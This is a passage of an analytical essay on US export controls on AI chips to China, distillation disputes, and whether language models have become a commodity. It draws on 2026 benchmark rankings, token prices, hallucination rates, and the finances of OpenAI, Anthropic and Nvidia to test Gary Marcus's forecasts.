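Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) contains the clearest early version of the argument that chip scarcity led to more efficient methods. Chinese engineers could not "brute-force their way" to good models by using more chips, so they looked for ways to do more with fewer. The argument relies on DeepSeek's reported training costs and doesn't separate the effect of scarcity from the skill of DeepSeek's engineers. Amodei thought their skill was the main cause.

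Later evidence on what Chinese models cost to use is mixed. In September 2025, CAISI found that an American model could match DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost on average. By April 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI used the developers' list prices, which depend on profit margins as well as efficiency.

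A better example came in November 2026. Z.ai was late with a model of about 3 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. In the meantime it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion, and said a new design let it match models three or four times larger. If that is right, a company short of computing power found a way to use less of it. This is the best supported of the three claims. But while it shows that scarcity had a useful side effect for China, it is little evidence of whether the benefit outweighed the loss of the chips.

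China has responded to the export controls by building its own chips, as Marcus had warned. Graylin says the controls "clearly accelerated" domestic alternatives, that developers including DeepSeek and Zhipu are adapting models to run on them, and that some models have been trained on them. After Washington opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing required Chinese companies to get approval before buying it, and Graylin cites remarks by Lutnick suggesting that Nvidia had sold none. The approval requirement suggests that Beijing does not expect to depend on Nvidia indefinitely.

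Despite faster progress, even Graylin puts Chinese chips one or two generations behind, and he accepts that controls on chipmaking tools have limited Chinese manufacturers in the near term. In China Daily's report, the former head of a government research academy complains that domestic chips use different software systems, so developers lose time adapting models to each one. By November 2026, Chinese labs still had a lot to fear from losing rented Nvidia chips, so domestic chips were not a full substitute. The controls may yet create a strong competitor to Nvidia, but through 2026 they had mainly given China a stronger motive to build one.

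Graylin's strongest evidence is that the gap shrank while Washington was adding export controls. His estimate that China trails by two to three months is at the low end of the estimates, but CAISI's figures also moved in China's favour during 2026.

The best evidence on the other side came late in the year. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all overseas computing power. Z.ai feared that the new rule would push its delayed model into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the same pressure, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, says the lag could reach nine months.

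These are forecasts, and the companies might exaggerate to get the rule softened. But Moonshot was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, which gave it a reason to play down such problems. The forecasts are also specific enough to check. If Moonshot releases another major model by the middle of 2027 without foreign chips, its fears were overdone.

They also suggest why the gap narrowed earlier. If losing rented chips would double the time between Moonshot's releases, the company had been relying heavily on those chips. In that case, the controls failed partly because they left a large loophole for renting chips, which is a different problem from scarcity making China stronger.

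### Why the record is not a clean test

A fair test would compare China under strict controls with China under none, and neither existed. Brookings had pointed out in January 2025 that Chinese companies could buy restricted chips on a black market or use machines in other countries. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that Washington's later decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule gave Chinese firms abroad a way to get chips for about a year, and that nobody knows how many they got. Greenberg Traurig, however, says the licence requirement had been in force since 2023. Either way, the rules for Chinese companies were at best unclear for a year.

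Distillation makes China's lag even harder to measure. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. It cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect those models' outputs. The committees were arguing for tougher policy, and China rejects such accusations as baseless.

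Graylin replies that nearly all labs distil from one another, and that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their progress comes from theft. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, credits Kimi K3 largely to talent, infrastructure and resources. She also compares distillation to teaching students to pass tests, so distillation may be another reason Chinese models do better on familiar benchmarks than on CAISI's private ones.

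Z.ai's delay is more informative than either side's general claims. One of the Reuters sources attributed it partly to safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic had introduced against distillation. If those safeguards slowed Z.ai, distillation had been helping it. That qualifies Marcus's account of why leads are short, because a company can at least partly restrict access to its model's answers, even though it can't take back a method that everyone understands.

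A clearer test may still be hard to get, because the American companies improved their safeguards at about the time that Commerce restricted rented chips. If the gap widens in 2027, defenders of export controls will claim the credit, but it will be difficult to tell how much the controls contributed.

### Racing and talking

The uncertainty has not made either government less competitive. In July 2026 Donald Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation, which Beijing called "technological bullying". Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the White House was drafting plans to make other countries choose a side. BIS (2026) described the chips as "super intelligence" technology when it announced the November rule.

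By 2026, though, officials cared about whose models the rest of the world would use, as well as who had the best one. The House committees warned that American companies were coming to depend on cheap Chinese models, and quoted an instruction from China's cabinet to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Graylin doubts that there is a master plan. He attributes the open releases to competition among Chinese companies, each with its own commercial reasons. A country whose models are a few months behind can still supply most of the world's users.

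The two governments were also talking about AI. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes both countries as racing to build more powerful models while voicing concern about them. After a summit in September, Axios reported that Washington had announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this. The remote-access rule, which BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council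 wrote, took effect the same month.

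## Whether language models have become a commodity

When Marcus wrote that AI companies had almost no moat left, he combined three claims: rivals soon match any advance, customers can swap one company's model for another's, and competition leaves nobody much profit. One of these can be true without the others. Coca-Cola and Pepsi, for example, can copy each other's new flavours, yet both have made good money for a century. The figures from autumn 2026 best fit the claim that rivals soon match any advance.

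### How long a lead lasts

The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of knowledge, coding, science and office work into a single index. When it introduced a new version on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by one point (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A day later, Google took first place with a model available only to selected users (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 17 November Anthropic led again, and OpenAI had just released the second-placed model (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

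| Date in 2026 | First place | Score | Best model from another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 58 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 57 |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 59 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), 58 |
| 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 65 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), about 62 |

A day later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, which scored 61. Marcus said in a podcast, summarised by 龙 in *AI空头”思考*, that no company now keeps a lead for more than two weeks. Google's lead lasted at most twenty days, so he was roughly right for that autumn.

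Anthropic used a lot of computing power to gain its three-point lead. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model averaged $26.54 and 44 minutes per task, while Opus 5.5 had cost $10.04 per task a few weeks earlier. A ranking like this partly measures how long a company lets its model work on each problem, and a rival with enough chips can match that.

OpenAI and Anthropic also matched each other in mathematics. On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that it takes exponential time to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of simple logical conditions can all hold at once. Anthropic posted its own the same month. On 23 November first Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute a matrix's permanent, a relative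 of the easily computed determinant, grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in his November post *VP ≠ VNP*, called it the year's most important result in his field so far.

Marcus attributes short leads to labs copying each other, but that doesn't fit the first of these cases. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, dates its model's discovery of the core algorithm to 16 October, ten days before OpenAI published. The two companies seem to have reached the result independently, with similar methods and resources. If so, keeping results secret would not make leads much longer, and a lasting technical advantage would be harder to maintain than if labs were merely copying each other.

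The same results count heavily against Marcus's bet that advances would become more incremental. The VP versus VNP problem had been open since the late 1970s. Also in November, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On the podcast, Marcus argued that pure scaling had run its course by about 2024 and that models now improve because of the software around them, such as code interpreters. He traces this software to the older symbolic tradition in AI. He may be right about why models improve, but his bet was about how large the advances would be.

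### Whether customers can swap one model for another

For everyday questions, the models are nearly interchangeable. Arena is a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In its ranking for 9 to 15 November, reported in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,526 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, had 1,487. A gap of 39 points means that voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time, an advantage few people would pay much extra for.

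The models differ more on harder tasks. On the October version of Artificial Analysis's index, the best released open-weight models were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, both at 32. That was 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and below Claude Haiku 5.5, a much cheaper Anthropic model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were still unreleased, scored 46 and had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the index's nine tests. Five companies led at least one test each. A buyer with a specific job therefore has reason to compare models, which is unnecessary with a true commodity like wheat.

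Open weights come closest to making a model a commodity, because any cloud company can download the model and sell access to it, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Could this be the Frontier Labs’ WeWork moment?* that Chinese open-weight models had "forced price wars". CAISI found that in April DeepSeek's V4 Pro was usually cheaper to use than its closest American match.

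By November, American companies were undercutting each other's prices, and often their own. They charge by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below its predecessor, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same as Anthropic's Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) lists Neon's token prices as 25% below those of Carbon, which Google had introduced three weeks earlier. OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol equalled the October score of GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

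Artificial Analysis also plots models by score and cost per task, and identifies those that no other model beats on both. In mid-November, all of these models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. By this measure, no Chinese model was the best value at any level of performance, though a company that runs open weights on its own hardware may pay less than list prices.

Marcus said on the podcast that token prices had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude in two or three years. That can only be true if model quality is held fixed, because the newest models are still expensive. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, and its best model in late 2026 cost about a quarter as much for input and two-thirds as much for output. Newer models also write far more tokens per task as they reason.

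Customers keep buying the more expensive models. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol scored three points below Opus 5.5 on the index at about an eighth of the cost per task, and the most expensive of the ten top-scoring models was another Anthropic model. Yet Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), most of that revenue came from token use and a smaller part from subscriptions. Customers who pay by the token are probably the easiest to lose to a cheaper rival, so many of them must have wanted the extra few points or something the index doesn't measure.

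### Hallucinations

A buyer might pay for reliability, which varies widely among the leading models. Artificial Analysis asks them factual questions on many topics and reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining to answer.

| Model | Company | Hallucination rate, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |
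| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

The rate covers only the questions a model failed to get right, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. Carbon answered 58% of all questions correctly, so its 11% rate means it gave a false answer to about one question in twenty.

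These results support Marcus's forecast that hallucinations would persist. Two of the three leading companies were selling models that guessed on at least half of the questions they couldn't answer correctly, and OpenAI's figure rose from one version of Astra to the next. But Google's 4% shows that a company can train a model to decline such questions far more often, so the problem is less built-in than he suggests. The gap between rates of 4% and 59% also weakens his claim that the models are alike, because it would matter to a buyer such as a law firm.

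### Whether competition removes profit

In January 2025 Marcus put OpenAI's revenue at roughly $5 billion. By the end of November 2026 its annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, as cited in *Fortune*'s December article *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*. The article also reports that the figure had barely changed in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

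In September the press widely reported OpenAI's annualized revenue as $70 billion. Axios explained in October, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that this figure had been adjusted upward to count sales through partners in full. Anthropic counts such sales in full, so a direct comparison of the two companies' revenue overstates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's.

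Tenfold growth in sales is consistent with Marcus's prediction that profits would be scarce. In the third quarter OpenAI took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's November report *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. It spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Serving more customers takes more computing power, and because leads are short, a company has only months, sometimes weeks, to earn back what it spent on a model before it needs a better one.

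Anthropic is the harder case for Marcus. Its October filing, made before a planned public sale of shares, showed an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of the year. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same period, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting adjustment reflecting the company's rising valuation, according to The Register, quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026).

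An update on 2 November added third-quarter results. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. In the second quarter it had made an operating profit of $974 million. The loss includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

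Marcus dismisses the profitable quarter, saying that customers were using too many tokens and that Elon Musk was heavily subsidising Anthropic. He gives no figure for the subsidy. One good quarter is weak evidence of a lasting business, but it is more than one would expect from his account of the industry.

Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's third-quarter revenue compared with the second quarter, slightly more than its operating loss. That is evidence of the price war Marcus predicted, but computing power cost the company much more. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that capacity rented at short notice cost $5 billion. Anthropic told investors that such capacity costs significantly more than what it gets under long contracts.

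Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, to escape those prices. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The plan makes sense if revenue keeps multiplying, but it could ruin the company if revenue growth stalls, so Marcus could be right about the danger even without a price war.

Marcus has also changed his explanation without saying so. In January 2025 he argued that moats were vanishing because a good model no longer needed vast numbers of chips. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published on 13 November, Marcus (2026) calls training "ridiculously expensive and getting more expensive", and cites a report that the Claude 5.5 family cost $10 billion to develop. Cheap training and expensive training could each keep profits low, but they have opposite effects on competition. If entry costs $10 billion, very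 few companies can compete at the top, and the survivors may eventually be able to raise prices. They may also keep undercutting one another for decades, like the airlines in his other comparison.

### Cheaper models, more use

As Nvidia's shares fell in January 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the Jevons paradox. The English economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's consumption of coal, because people found many new uses for cheaper power. Nadella predicted that AI would likewise become "a commodity we just can't get enough of".

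If a company halves its price, its revenue rises only if customers more than double their use. Anthropic's use appears to have grown enough in the third quarter to outweigh its price cuts, since it gave up $600 million to them and still took in $5.4 billion more than in the second. But its models also improved, so lower prices may not account for all of the growth. Nadella conceded a good deal to Marcus by using the word "commodity". Jevons's explanation of why people would burn more coal doesn't establish that mine owners would get rich.

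Nadella's company rents out computing power, so he had little reason to worry about that. Morningstar, the investment research firm, has argued that value may move from model makers to cloud companies, which can sell access to whichever model customers prefer. Anthropic's $5 billion bill supports this view. But the short seller Jim Chanos, who appeared on the podcast with Marcus, said that the big cloud companies' returns on new investment peaked in 2024 and would fall below their cost of capital by mid-2027 if the trend continued. Chanos has a financial interest in this view because he makes money when share prices fall. He thought Microsoft and Meta were doing best because Microsoft already has business customers and Meta has consumers, though neither of these is a technical advantage over competitors.

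### Nvidia and the autumn sell-off

Marcus's warning about Nvidia came true within a day but then looked wrong for nearly two years. On 27 January 2025 the shares fell almost 17%, wiping out $589 billion of market value, a record according to GZERO Media. Nvidia's revenue was $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended the day before. In the quarter it reported on 17 November 2026, revenue was $115.8 billion and net income was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. Demand for its chips had grown, and Amodei's prediction that companies would spend their savings on smarter models was much more accurate than Marcus's warning.

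By then the shares were falling anyway. Marcus's November post gives six-month losses of 29% for Nvidia, 35% for Oracle and 54% for CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips. In December, 24/7 Wall St. calculated that the main index of chip stocks had lost a quarter of its value over October and November (*Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*).

Commoditization alone is unlikely to explain the fall. In November, Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive with immediate effect. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and about whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. Marcus himself names Huang's departure and the election as triggers.

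His better argument concerns the source of Nvidia's sales. Nvidia had invested in or financed many of the companies that buy its chips, and Marcus expects its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, to do less of this. To the extent that Nvidia funded its own customers, its record revenue overstates what they could afford from their own earnings. Three days later, in *Game over, man*, Marcus (2026) argued more generally that nobody can sell chips forever to companies that make no profit from them. So far, events have supported this warning more than his original one about efficient models.

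In the post of 13 November, Marcus also admitted that "hypey valuations" had lasted "a *lot* longer" than he expected. He now thought the bubble was bursting, and said that Anthropic had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion and would be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. Even $1.5 trillion is about ten times OpenAI's valuation when Marcus compared that company to WeWork.
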